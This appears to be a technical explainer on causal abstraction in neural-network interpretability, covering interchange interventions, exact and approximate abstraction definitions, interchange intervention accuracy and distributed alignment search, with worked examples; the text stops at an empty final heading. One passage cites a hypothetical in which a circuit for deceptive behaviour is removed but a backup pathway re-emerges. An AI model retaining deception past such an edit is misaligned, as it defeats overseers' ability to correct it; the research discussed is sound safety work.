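# Does a simplified neural network respond to interventions as the original does?

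## What does it mean to match under interventions?

A trained neural network is a long chain of arithmetic that uses millions or billions of numbers, called weights, set by an automatic training process. People who want to understand such a network, or run it with less computation, often replace it with something simpler, such as a short algorithm, a smaller network, or a diagram of the few parts that seem to matter. They usually check whether the replacement gives the same outputs. That check is weak, because two calculations can give the same output for every input and still work differently inside. The difference shows when someone changes an intermediate value and lets the rest of the calculation run. Causal abstraction is the theory of when a simpler model and the original also agree under such changes.

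### Activations, layers and logits

A network consists of layers of neurons, and each neuron holds one number, its activation. To compute it, the neuron multiplies each activation in the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and a constant (the bias), and applies a non-linear function to the total. A common choice, ReLU, turns negative totals into zero and leaves the others unchanged. The last layer has one neuron for each possible output, and its activations are the logits, raw scores that a final step converts into probabilities. A network that answers yes or no has two logits, and its answer is the one with the larger logit. A language model has a logit for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary.

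Most language models are transformers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of networks, describes the transformer's layers as reading from and writing to a shared channel, the residual stream. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and a small feed-forward network, which transforms the content at each position separately. Both add their output to the stream without overwriting anything, so the stream at any layer is the encoding of the input plus the sum of everything earlier components wrote. This makes it easy to experiment on one component at a time. A researcher can subtract a head's output from the stream or replace it with something else, and the later layers then compute from the altered sum.

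### The network as a causal model

A causal model is a set of variables, each with a mechanism, which is a rule that computes the variable's value from the values of other variables. Running the model means starting from the variables that depend on no others and working forward until every variable has a value.

A trained network already has this form. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) describes the neurons as the variables and the multiplications by weight matrices as the mechanisms. One can also choose larger variables, such as each attention head's output or a whole layer.

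A complete causal account of any network exists from the start, but it is useless to a human reader. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) begins with this observation. It also points out that researchers can measure and set every variable in a network exactly, which they can't do with weather, brains or economies. Researchers can therefore test claims about a network's internal structure directly by experiment.

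An algorithm is also a causal model, with a variable for each intermediate result and a mechanism for each step. So we can set a variable in either the network or its proposed simplification to a value it would not otherwise have had, and ask what happens.

### Hard, soft and interchange interventions

An intervention overrides part of a causal model and lets the rest run. A hard intervention fixes a variable at a value, whatever its mechanism would have produced. A soft intervention gives the variable a new mechanism, so a hard intervention is the special case where that mechanism is a constant. Geiger and colleagues illustrate both with a model of two variables, where X is a digit and Y is true when X is greater than 5. Setting Y to true regardless of X is a hard intervention. Making Y true when X is at most 5 is a soft one, since Y still depends on X. In a network, holding a neuron at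 zero is a hard intervention, and recomputing it as a weighted sum of its neighbours is a soft one.

Supplying an input also counts as a hard intervention on the input variables. Ordinary testing feeds in examples and compares outputs, so it intervenes only on the first layer.

Further in, the experimenter has to decide what value to write. Zero is convenient, but a given neuron may never be at zero in normal operation, and then it is hard to know what the altered network's behaviour tells us about the unaltered one. The interchange intervention gets its values from the network itself. It takes two inputs, a base and a source:

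1. Run the network on the source and record the activation of interest.
2. Run it on the base, but overwrite that activation with the recorded one.
3. Let the later layers finish, and read the output.

The recorded value is one that the network actually produces, and its obvious counterpart in the simplified model is the value that the corresponding variable takes on the same source input. But the combination of a source value with the other activations from the base input is usually new to the network, so the outcome can't be looked up in a table of inputs and outputs. In much of the literature on language models, this operation is called activation patching.

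### Adding three numbers

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method with a network that adds three numbers. A variant of that example shows how a match can fail. In the variant, the network adds a, b and c by first computing a + b, carrying c along unchanged, and then adding c to the result. Someone who has seen only its inputs and outputs proposes that it first computes b + c and then adds a. The proposed calculation gives the same output as the network for every input, because the order of addition doesn't change the sum.

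Now take (1, 2, 3) as the base and (4, 5, 7) as the source, and swap the intermediate sum.

| | Network (a + b first) | Explanation (b + c first) |
|---|---|---|
| Base (1, 2, 3) | 3 + 3 = 6 | 5 + 1 = 6 |
| Source (4, 5, 7) | 9 + 7 = 16 | 12 + 4 = 16 |
| Base, with the source's intermediate sum | 9 + 3 = 12 | 12 + 1 = 13 |

The explanation gives 13 where the network gives 12, so it is wrong about how the network adds.

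Some pairs of inputs would not have exposed the error. With (4, 5, 6) as the source, the network again gives 9 + 3 = 12, and the explanation gives 11 + 1, also 12. The two agree under the swap exactly when a and c change by the same amount between base and source. If all the numbers are random digits from 0 to 9, that happens for 6.7% of pairs. A handful of swaps would very probably catch this error, but a single swap might not. An introduction to the method from the Stanford AI Lab uses the base (1, 3, 5) and the source (4, 5, 6), which do distinguish the two orders of addition. Adding a and b first gives 14, while adding b and c first gives 12.

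Looking for b + c somewhere else in the network's middle layer can't save the explanation here, because the layer's state doesn't determine b + c. The inputs (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3) leave the layer in exactly the same state, a sum of 3 and a carried 3, but b + c is 5 for the first input and 4 for the second.

Trained networks match simple algorithms less neatly. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) trained GPT-2 small, an early language model, to add three numbers with perfect accuracy, then used interchange interventions to test all three possible orders of addition. Adding the first two numbers first fitted best, which they attribute to the model reading from left to right, so that it has no access to the third number while it processes the second. But in the middle layers, none of the three orders matched the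 model under every intervention. They also note that infinitely many algorithms fit any input-output task, because one can always add steps that do nothing. Testing on more inputs therefore cannot narrow the candidates to one.

### The commuting condition

A general statement of the requirement needs two maps. The state map τ takes a full set of the original network's activations and returns values for the simplified model's variables. The intervention map ω takes an intervention on the original network and returns the corresponding intervention on the simplified model.

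The state map usually discards detail. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a small hand-built network that compares two inputs, x and y, using one neuron that computes ReLU(x − y) and another that computes ReLU(y − x). Both neurons are at zero when the inputs are equal, and exactly one is positive when they differ. The state map returns "same" if the two activations are equal and "different" otherwise, which reduces two real numbers to one yes-or-no variable and loses the size of the difference.

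The match holds when it makes no difference whether one intervenes first and translates afterwards, or translates first and then intervenes. Write L for the original network, H for the simplified model, i for an intervention on L, and Run for the values that all the variables take once the computation has finished. The condition is then

$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

for every intervention i that ω covers. On the left, one intervenes on the network, runs it and translates the result. On the right, one translates the intervention, applies it to the simplified model and runs that. Mathematicians say that two such routes commute.

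In the adding example, i supplies the input (1, 2, 3) and sets the network's intermediate sum to 9. Its counterpart ω(i) supplies the same input and sets the explanation's intermediate sum to 12, the value of b + c on the source. The left side outputs 12 and the right side outputs 13, so the condition fails. If the explanation had added a and b first, ω(i) would have set its sum to 9, and both sides would have output 12.

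If i just supplies an input, the condition requires only that the two models agree on that input. Matching under interventions therefore includes agreement on outputs, but the other interventions that ω covers are harder to match.

Matching need not cover every possible intervention. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) gives an example in which one high-level variable summarises two yes-or-no variables. Setting both to yes corresponds to setting the summary to 1, but setting only one has no high-level counterpart, because the summary would still depend on the other. A claim that two models match therefore always concerns some range of interventions, and it is easy to satisfy when that range is narrow. The next section gives the exact versions of the relation. In practice, the equation rarely holds for every intervention, so researchers report how often it does, most commonly as interchange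 intervention accuracy, the share of sampled swaps on which the two models' outputs agree.

### The kinds of simplified model

Five kinds of simplified model come up in this research, and the evidence about them differs a good deal.

- A hand-written algorithm, like the two orders of addition above, is a researcher's hypothesis about the steps a network goes through.
- With a transformer compiled from a program, the program comes first: software translates it into weights, and the program is then the natural candidate for a simplified model of the resulting network.
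- A pruned and folded network is the original with some units taken out, each replaced by a constant or by a combination of other units, which the next layer's weights and biases then absorb.
- A circuit is a subset of the network's components and the connections between them, which its discoverers hold responsible for one particular behaviour.
- A sparse replacement model substitutes wider layers, trained to reproduce the originals' outputs with only a few units active at a time, in the hope that each unit will stand for something a person can recognise.

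Only some of these guarantee anything about internal structure. For instance, training a sparse layer to reproduce activations doesn't directly constrain how the layer computes them, and Barez and colleagues warn that it may use a different algorithm from the network's own.

### Predictions that depend on the match

People usually want a simplified model so they can predict what will happen if they alter the original network, or what that network will do on inputs nobody has tried. They rarely want it for its outputs alone, since the original network can supply those.

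Suppose an engineer believes that the adding network's intermediate sum is b + c and sets it to zero. For the input (1, 2, 3), the engineer expects 1, because only a should remain. The network returns 3, the value of c. Comparing the unaltered models could not have revealed this error. Such errors matter more when the alteration is meant to make a system safe. Barez and colleagues imagine a report that a circuit for deceptive behaviour is gone, although a backup pathway emerged after its removal. They add that even a mechanism that has passed causal tests does not guarantee control over the behaviour. A match under interventions supports predictions about the interventions it covers, and an engineer's edit may not be among them.

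A simplified model can also match the original on familiar inputs but diverge on unfamiliar ones. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to match brackets, then simplified the vectors that determine where attention goes by reducing them to as few as four dimensions. On bracket patterns seen in training, the simplified version nearly always made the same prediction as the original. On new patterns it diverged considerably, although the original still handled almost all of them correctly. A second simplification, which put all the attention on the single highest-scoring position, also diverged from the original, but by performing slightly better on deeper nesting than the training data contained. These experiments varied the inputs and did not swap internal values. They are therefore evidence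 against relying on matching outputs, but they do not show that a simplified model that matched the original well under interventions would have done better.

There is some evidence that matching under interventions helps predict how a model will behave on new inputs. Huang and colleagues tried to predict whether a language model's answers would be correct, including on altered versions of a task, such as a question about price ranges with the dollar sign changed to a lira sign. Their best method starts from an algorithm that fits the model's internals on familiar inputs. It takes the internal value that the model computes for a new input, swaps it into runs on familiar ones, and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Across five tasks, this improved on earlier methods by an average of 13.84% in AUC-ROC, a measure of how well a score ranks right answers above wrong ones.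 The method estimates only whether an answer will be right, not what a wrong answer will be.

Geiger and colleagues discuss this result in their essay on computational explanation. They think that whether a match predicts behavior on new inputs depends on how the network implements the algorithm. To get the lira question right, the network has to feed the new symbol into the same internal comparison that it uses for dollars. There is reason to expect this if the variables in the explanation correspond to quantities the network itself uses. If the correspondence exists only through a contrived translation, they think it is unlikely to extend to new inputs, even if the commuting condition holds on all the old ones.

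## When is the match exact?

The commuting condition doesn't specify which state map to use, which intervention map to use, or which interventions to cover. Anyone free to choose all three can make almost any two models match. Each of the stricter conditions below removes some of that freedom, and most of them exist because someone found two models that matched formally but clearly shouldn't have.

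### Exact transformation

Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, introduced the weakest condition, exact transformation. They had in mind systems such as gases and brains, where some causes are random, so that an intervention leads to a probability distribution over states instead of a single state. Write $P_L^{\,i}$ for the distribution over the original's states after intervention i, and $P_H^{\,\omega(i)}$ for the distribution over the simplified model's states after the corresponding intervention. The condition is

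$$\tau\big(P_L^{\,i}\big) = P_H^{\,\omega(i)}$$

for every allowed intervention i. When a network runs on a known input nothing is random, and this becomes the equation of the previous section.

The state map τ may be any function, but the intervention map ω has to meet two requirements. One is that it must be surjective, meaning every allowed intervention on the simplified model corresponds to at least one on the original. Otherwise the simplified model could make predictions about interventions that nobody can carry out.

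The map ω from interventions on the original to interventions on the simplified model must also preserve order. Rubenstein and colleagues describe a room with two light bulbs and a window, where the only possible interventions are to remove one bulb or both. Removing both extends removing one, since a person can remove the first bulb and then the second without undoing anything. The counterpart of removing both must therefore extend the counterpart of removing one, so that someone reasoning with the simplified model can also add interventions step by step. One intervention's counterpart may extend another's even when the original interventions are not ordered this way. If this were ruled out, ω would have to be one-to-one, and the simplified model would need as many interventions as the original.

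Exact transformation already excludes some bad simplifications. Medical researchers once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease, and their experiments gave conflicting results about whether raising it did harm. Rubenstein and colleagues attribute the conflict to the choice of variable, because total cholesterol is the sum of LDL, which raises the risk, and HDL, which lowers it. Two diets can raise the total by the same amount, one through LDL and the other through HDL, and have opposite effects on the heart. Both diets correspond to the same intervention on the total, so a model that contains only the total can't predict both results.

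### τ-abstraction

*Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) shows that even two models with nothing in common can be exact transformations of each other. This happens when the only intervention allowed is doing nothing, all the probability is on a single context (a setting of the external causes, which for a network is an input), and the state map sends every state of each model to the single state that the other ends up in.

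They fix this by requiring the equation to hold for every probability distribution over contexts. They prove that this is equivalent to having one fixed translation of contexts under which the two models agree in every context. For a network, this means that the two models agree on each individual input.

Another bad pair of models passes because ω can be chosen freely. Both models have two yes-or-no variables, A and B. In the first, B copies A. In the second, A and B have separate causes and don't affect each other. Suppose the allowed interventions set A alone in the first model, and set A and B to the same value in the second. If ω pairs "set A to 1" with "set both to 1", and likewise for 0, and the states are left untranslated, the models agree on every allowed intervention, in both directions, even though only the first contains a causal link between A and B. Beckers and Halpern reply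 that if A means the same thing in both models, setting A in one should correspond to setting A in the other.

So they derive ω from τ. Start with an intervention that sets some variables X to the values x, and collect every state of the original in which X has those values. Call this set Rst(x), and translate all of it with τ. The counterpart is to set Y to y if

$$\tau(\mathrm{Rst}(x)) = \mathrm{Rst}(y),$$

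that is, if the translated states are exactly the simplified model's states in which Y has the values y. If no Y and y satisfy this, the intervention has no counterpart.

They also require τ to be surjective, so that every state of the simplified model is the translation of some state of the original. Otherwise, one could add a switch to the simplified model that is on in every translated state, give the model arbitrary behaviour when the switch is off, and still have a match.

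Together these changes give τ-abstraction. A researcher still chooses which interventions on the original to allow, but τ settles what each one corresponds to.

### Strong and constructive abstraction

Under strong abstraction, every intervention on the original that has a counterpart under τ counts, so there is no longer a choice about which to include. Every possible intervention on the simplified model must also be the counterpart of some intervention on the original.

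Beckers and Halpern think strong abstraction is sometimes too strict a requirement. In one of their examples, an object has a velocity, a height and a mass, and the simplified model describes only its kinetic and potential energy. Fixing the mass at 2 leaves every pair of energies possible, given a suitable velocity and height, so by the definition the matching intervention on the simplified model is to do nothing. But if the velocity, height and mass are all 1, changing the mass to 2 doubles both energies, so strong abstraction fails. If we allow only interventions that set all three quantities at once, the energy model is a useful τ-abstraction.

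The match fails for a different reason in a grid of 100 by 100 black and white pixels. The simplified model has two variables, the number of black pixels in the upper half and the number in the left half. Both counts include the upper left quarter, so they can differ by at most 2,500. An intervention on the pixels therefore can't fix one count and leave the other free to take any value, even though the two counts look like separate variables in the simplified model.

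Constructive abstraction excludes such overlaps. It requires strong abstraction and a division of the original's variables into non-overlapping clusters, one for each variable of the simplified model, plus a possibly empty cluster of variables to ignore. The state map must compute each simplified variable from its own cluster alone.

Beckers and Halpern expected constructive abstraction to be the most useful version in practice. They also conjectured that strong abstraction is always constructive, perhaps under a few minor technical conditions that they did not state. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) gives examples of strong abstractions that are not constructive, so the conjecture can hold only if those conditions exclude them. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) still treats the constructive version as perhaps the paradigm case, and as particularly useful for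 AI models.

Individual neurons often make poor clusters, however. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues say that concepts in networks typically overlap, with one concept spread over many neurons and each neuron taking part in several concepts. Researchers therefore usually change coordinates before looking for a constructive abstraction. This change of coordinates is called the alignment map, and they often learn it from data. How much freedom the map is allowed matters, because without any limit nearly any network matches any algorithm that solves the same task.

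### Merging two units

This example shows what a constructive abstraction requires of a cluster. Two units, u1 and u2, take whole-number values from 0 to 9, and a later unit combines them with a third value, c. We want to replace u1 and u2 with a single variable, S = u1 + u2.

| Setting of (u1, u2) | S | Output if the rule is u1 + u2 + c | Output if the rule is u1 + 2·u2 + c |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 7 | 7 + c | 11 + c |
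| (5, 2) | 7 | 7 + c | 9 + c |

Both settings translate to S = 7, so the match is exact only if they affect the rest of the network in the same way. They do under the first rule, and the simplified model's output is S + c. Under the second rule, the two settings give 11 + c and 9 + c, and no formula in S and c can return both. Beckers and Halpern open their paper with a warning against this kind of merge, in which settings with the same sum lead to different outcomes. We can still merge u1 and u2 under the second rule if we define S as u1 + 2·u2, which makes the simplified model exact again.

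Even in the good case, an intervention on u1 alone has no counterpart in the simplified network. Setting u1 to 3 leaves S anywhere from 3 to 12, depending on u2. Setting S would fix it at a single value, and leaving it alone would allow its full range of 0 to 18, so the intervention on u1 matches neither. A researcher has to use the original network to find out what happens when u1 alone changes.

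The limited range of the units matters because, if u1 and u2 could be any real numbers, fixing u1 would leave every value of S possible. Beckers and Halpern's definition would then translate the intervention as doing nothing, as it does with the mass of the object, and strong abstraction would fail even for the harmless rule u1 + u2 + c. *Causal Abstraction for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of *Causal Abstraction*, avoids this problem by giving counterparts only to interventions that set whole clusters.

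### Three operations

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues also prove that every alignment between two sets of variables, meaning a division into clusters with a map for each, breaks down into three operations:

1. Marginalising removes the variables in the ignored cluster and connects whatever fed into them directly to whatever they fed. Folding a pruned unit into the next layer has a similar form.
2. Merging variables turns each cluster into a single variable whose value is the full list of the old values.
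3. Merging values treats some of those lists as the same value.

The proof applies them in this order. The second operation combines u1 and u2 into one variable with values such as (3, 4) and (5, 2), and the third replaces each pair with its sum. The pair still contains all the information that later units use, so the match can fail only at the third operation. The bad rule fails there because it treats (3, 4) and (5, 2) differently, although both sum to 7.

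Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues give the example of a network that finds the larger of two positive numbers, x1 and x2. Three neurons compute ReLU(x1 − x2), ReLU(x2 − x1) and ReLU(x1 + x2), and the output is half their sum. One of the first two is always zero and the other is the size of the difference, so the output is the larger number. Geiger and colleagues marginalise the third neuron, so that the output uses x1 and x2 directly, and merge the other two into one variable that holds a pair of values. They then reduce the pair to a yes-or-no variable that records whether x1 is at least as large as x2. The final model outputs x1 if the answer is yes and x2 if it is no.

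Each step is presented as a constructive abstraction, but the last one fails under an interchange intervention. Take (5, 4) as the base and (7, 4) as the source. The pair is (3, 0) on the source, so after the swap the network outputs half of 3 + 0 + 9, which is 6. In the final model, the yes-or-no variable is yes on both inputs, so the swap changes nothing and the output stays at 5. The network uses the size of the difference, which that variable doesn't record. The simplified model is still correct on every unaltered input, which makes the mistake easy to miss.

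Merging values is safe when nothing later depends on the distinctions it erases. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, in which a trainer has taught a bird to peck at anything red. Crimson and scarlet have the same effect on the bird, so a model needs to record only whether the target is red. Naming crimson as the cause would be misleading, because it would suggest that the bird would have ignored scarlet.

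### When the match is only approximate

All of these conditions fail at the first counterexample, and trained networks usually provide one. GPT-2's addition, for instance, followed none of the three possible orders under every intervention. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, therefore measure how far a simplified model is from an exact match. They choose a distance between states of the simplified model, then compare the two routes around the commuting condition for each allowed intervention and each context. The largest distance found is the error:

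$$d = \max_{i,\,u}\ \mathrm{dist}\Big(\tau\big(L_i(u)\big),\ H_{\omega(i)}(u')\Big)$$

Here u is a context, u′ is its translation, and $L_i(u)$ is the state that the original reaches in that context under intervention i. If there are several possible translations of contexts, the one that gives the smallest error is used. The simplified model is an approximate abstraction with tolerance α if d is at most α. When the tolerance is zero, this definition is the same as τ-abstraction.

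The distance depends on what the researcher cares about. If one of the simplified model's variables doesn't matter to them, its errors can have zero weight. The researcher can also measure either the worst-case error or the average, and the bad merge of u1 and u2 shows how much this choice can matter. When the output is u1 + 2·u2 + c, no rule based on S is exact. The best one is 1.5·S + c, which is off by half the difference between u1 and u2.

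- The worst error over all settings is 4.5, at (0, 9) and (9, 0).
- If every pair that adds up to a given S is equally likely, the average error is largest at S = 9, where it is 2.5.
- If all hundred pairs are equally likely, the average error is 1.65.
- The rule is exactly right for only 10 of the hundred pairs, those in which u1 and u2 are equal.

The figure of 2.5 follows a version that Beckers and colleagues propose for cases where people know only which high-level intervention they are making. Someone who sets a room to 70°F, for example, doesn't expect the heater to reach that average by superheating one corner and freezing the rest. Beckers and colleagues therefore assign probabilities to the different ways of carrying out each high-level intervention and average the error over them. They also average over contexts, but still take the largest error across high-level interventions.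 Another version measures the probability that the error exceeds some threshold, for people who don't mind small errors but want to avoid large ones.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues generalise further by letting the researcher choose any similarity measure, any distribution over interventions and any summary statistic. Interchange intervention accuracy is the special case that scores each test as a match or a mismatch and averages the scores.

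An average is a reasonable guide for someone who will make many ordinary interventions of the kind sampled, but someone planning a single unusual edit would want the worst case. Finding the worst case requires searching all allowed interventions, which is easy for a hundred pairs of digits. For a language model that search is infeasible, so some kind of proof would be needed instead.

When one simplification follows another, the error bound also depends on their order. Beckers and colleagues prove that if we replace an exact simplified model with one that is within α of it, the replacement is also within α of the original. If we instead replace the original with a network within α of it and then find an exact abstraction of that network, the bound becomes k times α, where k is the largest factor by which the state map magnifies a difference. A state map that turns activations into yes-or-no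 answers can turn a tiny difference in activation into the opposite answer. So even if every neuron in a compressed network stays close to its counterpart in the original, an algorithm that describes the compressed network perfectly may give wrong answers about the original.

### Jørgensen's puzzle

Suppose the network in the merging example produces equal values for u1 and u2 on every input. The rule 1.5·S + c then agrees with u1 + 2·u2 + c on every input. It also agrees after every interchange intervention on the pair, since a swap can only bring in another pair of equal values. The two formulas differ only when u1 and u2 are set to unequal values, such as (3, 4), which the network never produces by itself.

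Whether this match is exact depends on the definition. Beckers and Halpern require the state map to translate every setting of a cluster, including (3, 4). Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues allow maps that leave some settings untranslated, so a map can omit (3, 4). In their essay on computational explanation, Geiger and colleagues accept that, as a result, constructive abstraction concerns only interventions constrained by what happens in the model on its actual inputs.

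Jørgensen's *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, examines this point. A minimal version of the puzzle has a network with two inputs, x1 and x2. The network copies x1 into an intermediate variable and from there to the output, while x2 has no effect. The only inputs are (0, 0) and (1, 1). A proposed simplified model copies its single input into an intermediate variable and from there to its output, and its input is identified with x2.

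This simplified model gives the right output on both inputs. It also responds correctly when someone sets the intermediate variable, since the output copies that variable in both models. It is a valid abstraction by the definition Jørgensen uses, which tests interventions on intermediate variables. But it represents the wrong cause, so if the inputs also include (0, 1), the network outputs 0 and the simplified model outputs 1.

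Jørgensen thinks the purpose of the abstraction is to understand the mechanism well enough to predict outputs on new inputs. A wrong account of the mechanism ruins such predictions. Jørgensen therefore rejects, in advance, the defence that the abstraction is valid for the two inputs it covers and was never claimed to hold for others.

A commenter replied that every causal model depends on assumptions about its inputs. For any abstraction valid on n inputs, one can construct a network that behaves identically on those n and differently on one more. Jørgensen agreed, was not surprised, and suggested that researchers work out which assumptions would make their methods reasonable. The main complaint, however, was that an abstraction can misdescribe the mechanism even on the inputs it covers.

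Another commenter proposed attaching the condition "x1 = x2" to the simplified model. Networks learn shortcuts that work on nearly all their inputs and fail on contrived ones, and we ought to be able to state that limit when explaining their typical behaviour. Jørgensen replied that the condition would make the predictions correct but would not make the explanation good. Geiger and colleagues take nearly the opposite view in their essay, though they don't discuss the puzzle. They find it hard to see what more than a causal abstraction one could demand if the aim is to explain one precisely specified set of inputs and outputs, but they add that this is almost never the only aim.

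The definitions do differ on Jørgensen's example. Strong abstraction excludes the bad match because setting x2 to 1 while x1 stays at 0 is an intervention with a clear counterpart, and the two models then give different outputs. They match only while both inputs change together, just as Beckers and Halpern's models of A and B agreed only while the allowed interventions on one model set both variables to the same value. But this test means running the network on (0, 1), an input that by assumption never occurs. An experimenter can set internal units such as u1 and u2 separately even if no input ever does, but then has to decide whether the network's response to a state it never reaches is evidence about how it normally works.

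## How is the match measured?

A complete check of the commuting condition requires trying every intervention it covers. This is feasible for the adding network, which takes three digits as input, so there are 1,000 possible inputs and a million ways to pair a base with a source. Geiger and colleagues introduced this example and showed that if the two models agree on every pair for each intermediate variable, the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network.

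There are usually too many possible swaps to test them all, so researchers test only a sample. If a simplified image classifier keeps 256 units of a layer, and an intervention can swap any subset of them, a single pair of images allows 2²⁵⁶ swaps, or about 10⁷⁷. A language model also accepts far more inputs than anyone could list.

### One swap, step by step

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that locate variables inside language models, gives an example with two-digit addition. The hypothesis is that the language model carries the one.

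1. Sample a base, 17 + 25, and a source, 30 + 47.
2. Run the algorithm on the source and record the carry, which is 0. Then run it on the base with the carry changed from 1 to 0, so that it outputs 32 instead of 42.
3. Run the language model on the source and record the activations that supposedly hold the carry. Then run it on the base with those activations overwritten.
4. Compare the outputs. The test counts as a match if the language model answers 32, and as a mismatch if it answers anything else, including the correct sum.

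Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of matches. For N sampled pairs of a base b and a source s,

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{(b,s)} \mathbf{1}\big[L(b,s) = H(b,s)\big]$$

where L(b, s) and H(b, s) are the outputs of the original network and the simplified model after the swap, and the bracket is worth 1 if they are equal and 0 if not.

The test compares only outputs, so the researcher doesn't have to write down how activations translate into a carry of 0 or 1. But it also misses some mistakes. If a variable has no effect on the algorithm's output, and the researcher aligns it with activations that have no effect on the network's output, every swap matches, whatever those activations encode.

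The meaning of a score also depends on the sampled pairs. In half of the addition pairs in *MIB*, the source is random, and about half of those swaps leave the carry unchanged. In the other half of the pairs, the source always changes the carry. A swap with no effect on the language model would therefore score about 25%. Mueller and colleagues also discard every pair on which the model gets the base or the source wrong, so their scores reflect only how it reaches correct answers.

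### What KL divergence adds

A network outputs a probability for each possible answer, and IIA uses only the most likely one. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares all the probabilities. If the original network gives answer y the probability P(y) after a swap, and the simplified model gives it Q(y), the divergence is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_y P(y)\,\ln\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

It is zero when the probabilities are identical, and it has no upper limit.

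Suppose the original gives two possible answers probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49. A simplified model that gives them 0.99 and 0.01 picks the same answer, so IIA counts a match, but the divergence is 1.57. A simplified model that gives them 0.49 and 0.51 picks the other answer, so IIA counts a mismatch, although the divergence is only 0.0008. Someone who will use only the answer may prefer IIA. The divergence is more useful to someone who wants to know whether the simplified model's probabilities are also close together when the original's are. However, it requires the simplified model to output probabilities, as a pruned network does, and most hand-written algorithms don't output them.

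### Distributed alignment search

In step 3, the researcher already had a guess about which activations hold the carry. Early studies searched for such activations by trying one group of neurons after another. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) argue in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* that there are often too many groups to try and that variables can share neurons. Their method, distributed alignment search (DAS), learns new coordinates for a layer's activations and swaps values along those coordinates instead of swapping the values of neurons.

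They illustrate it with a tiny network that decides whether two inputs, x1 and x2, are both 1. Its two hidden neurons hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

$$h_1 = x_1\cos 20^\circ - x_2\sin 20^\circ, \qquad h_2 = x_1\sin 20^\circ + x_2\cos 20^\circ$$

The network outputs yes if h1 + h2 is more than 1.8, and this output is correct for all four inputs. The natural algorithm stores x1 and x2 separately and then combines them. A natural first guess is that h1 stores x1.

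With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, swapping the first variable gives the algorithm two 1s, so it answers yes. In the network, h1 rises from −0.34 to 0.60 while h2 stays at 0.94. Their sum is 1.54, so the network answers no, and the guessed alignment is wrong. But this is the only one of the sixteen possible swaps of h1 that fails, so the alignment still has an IIA of 94%. A network that always answered no would reach 75%.

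DAS makes the same swap in three steps:

1. Rotate the activations from the base and from the source with a matrix R.
2. Replace the chosen coordinates of the rotated base with those of the rotated source.
3. Rotate the result back and let the later layers run.

In symbols, the new activations are

$$h' = R^{-1}\big(P_{\mathrm{keep}}\,R\,h_{\mathrm{base}} + P_{\mathrm{swap}}\,R\,h_{\mathrm{source}}\big)$$

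where the two P's select the coordinates to keep and the coordinates to swap. In the example, R turns the activations back by 20 degrees, so the rotated base is (0, 1) and the rotated source is (1, 1). Swapping the first coordinate gives (1, 1), and rotating that back gives activations of 0.60 and 1.28. The sum is 1.88 and the network answers yes. With this rotation all the swaps match.

For a real network, nobody knows R in advance, so DAS starts with a random rotation and improves it by gradient descent, keeping the network and the algorithm fixed. Gradient descent can't use IIA, because a slight turn of R usually changes no answers. DAS instead minimises the cross-entropy, which equals the KL divergence from the algorithm's output to the network's when the algorithm puts all the probability on one answer. The researcher still has to choose the layer and the number of coordinates for each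 variable.

### The hierarchical equality task

Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a task that psychologists use to study reasoning about relations. The input is four objects, w, x, y and z, and the answer is yes if w = x and y = z are both true or both false. So (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) get a yes, and (A, B, C, C) gets a no. They trained a three-layer network that solved the task perfectly, even for objects it had not seen in training, and compared it with three algorithms. All three give the right answers, but they store different intermediate values. These are the IIA scores for a network with 16 neurons per layer and 8 swapped coordinates per variable:

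| What the algorithm stores | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether w = x and whether y = z | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Only whether w = x | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Only the identity of w | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

Guessing would give about 0.50. The first layer therefore holds both equalities, and the network has presumably combined them by the later layers. Without a rotation, a direct search of the first layer found no groups of neurons that scored above 0.60. The scores slightly overstate the match, because they are the best of three runs and come from the same pairs that Geiger and colleagues used to fit the rotation.

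A layer could also pass this test by storing w and x separately and leaving the comparison to later layers. To check for this, Geiger and colleagues learned a second rotation inside the coordinates for w = x and looked for the identity of w. The IIA was 0.51, so they concluded that the network stores the relation itself.

The same check gave the opposite result in a version of BERT, an early language model, further trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. DAS found a variable that seemed to record whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal", with an IIA of 100%. But this variable split almost perfectly into separate representations of the two words, with scores of 0.97 to 0.98. The perfect IIA therefore did not show whether the layer had already computed the relation or only represented the two words.

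Geiger and colleagues also ran DAS on untrained networks with random weights, which perform at chance on the equality task. DAS could not raise the IIA in small networks. It did raise the IIA when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input, because it had so many random directions to search. They take the result as evidence that DAS can't build new behaviour out of random structure, but it also means that scores from very wide layers need more scrutiny. This problem is much worse with nonlinear alignment maps, which can bend the coordinates as well as rotate them.

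### Scores for language models

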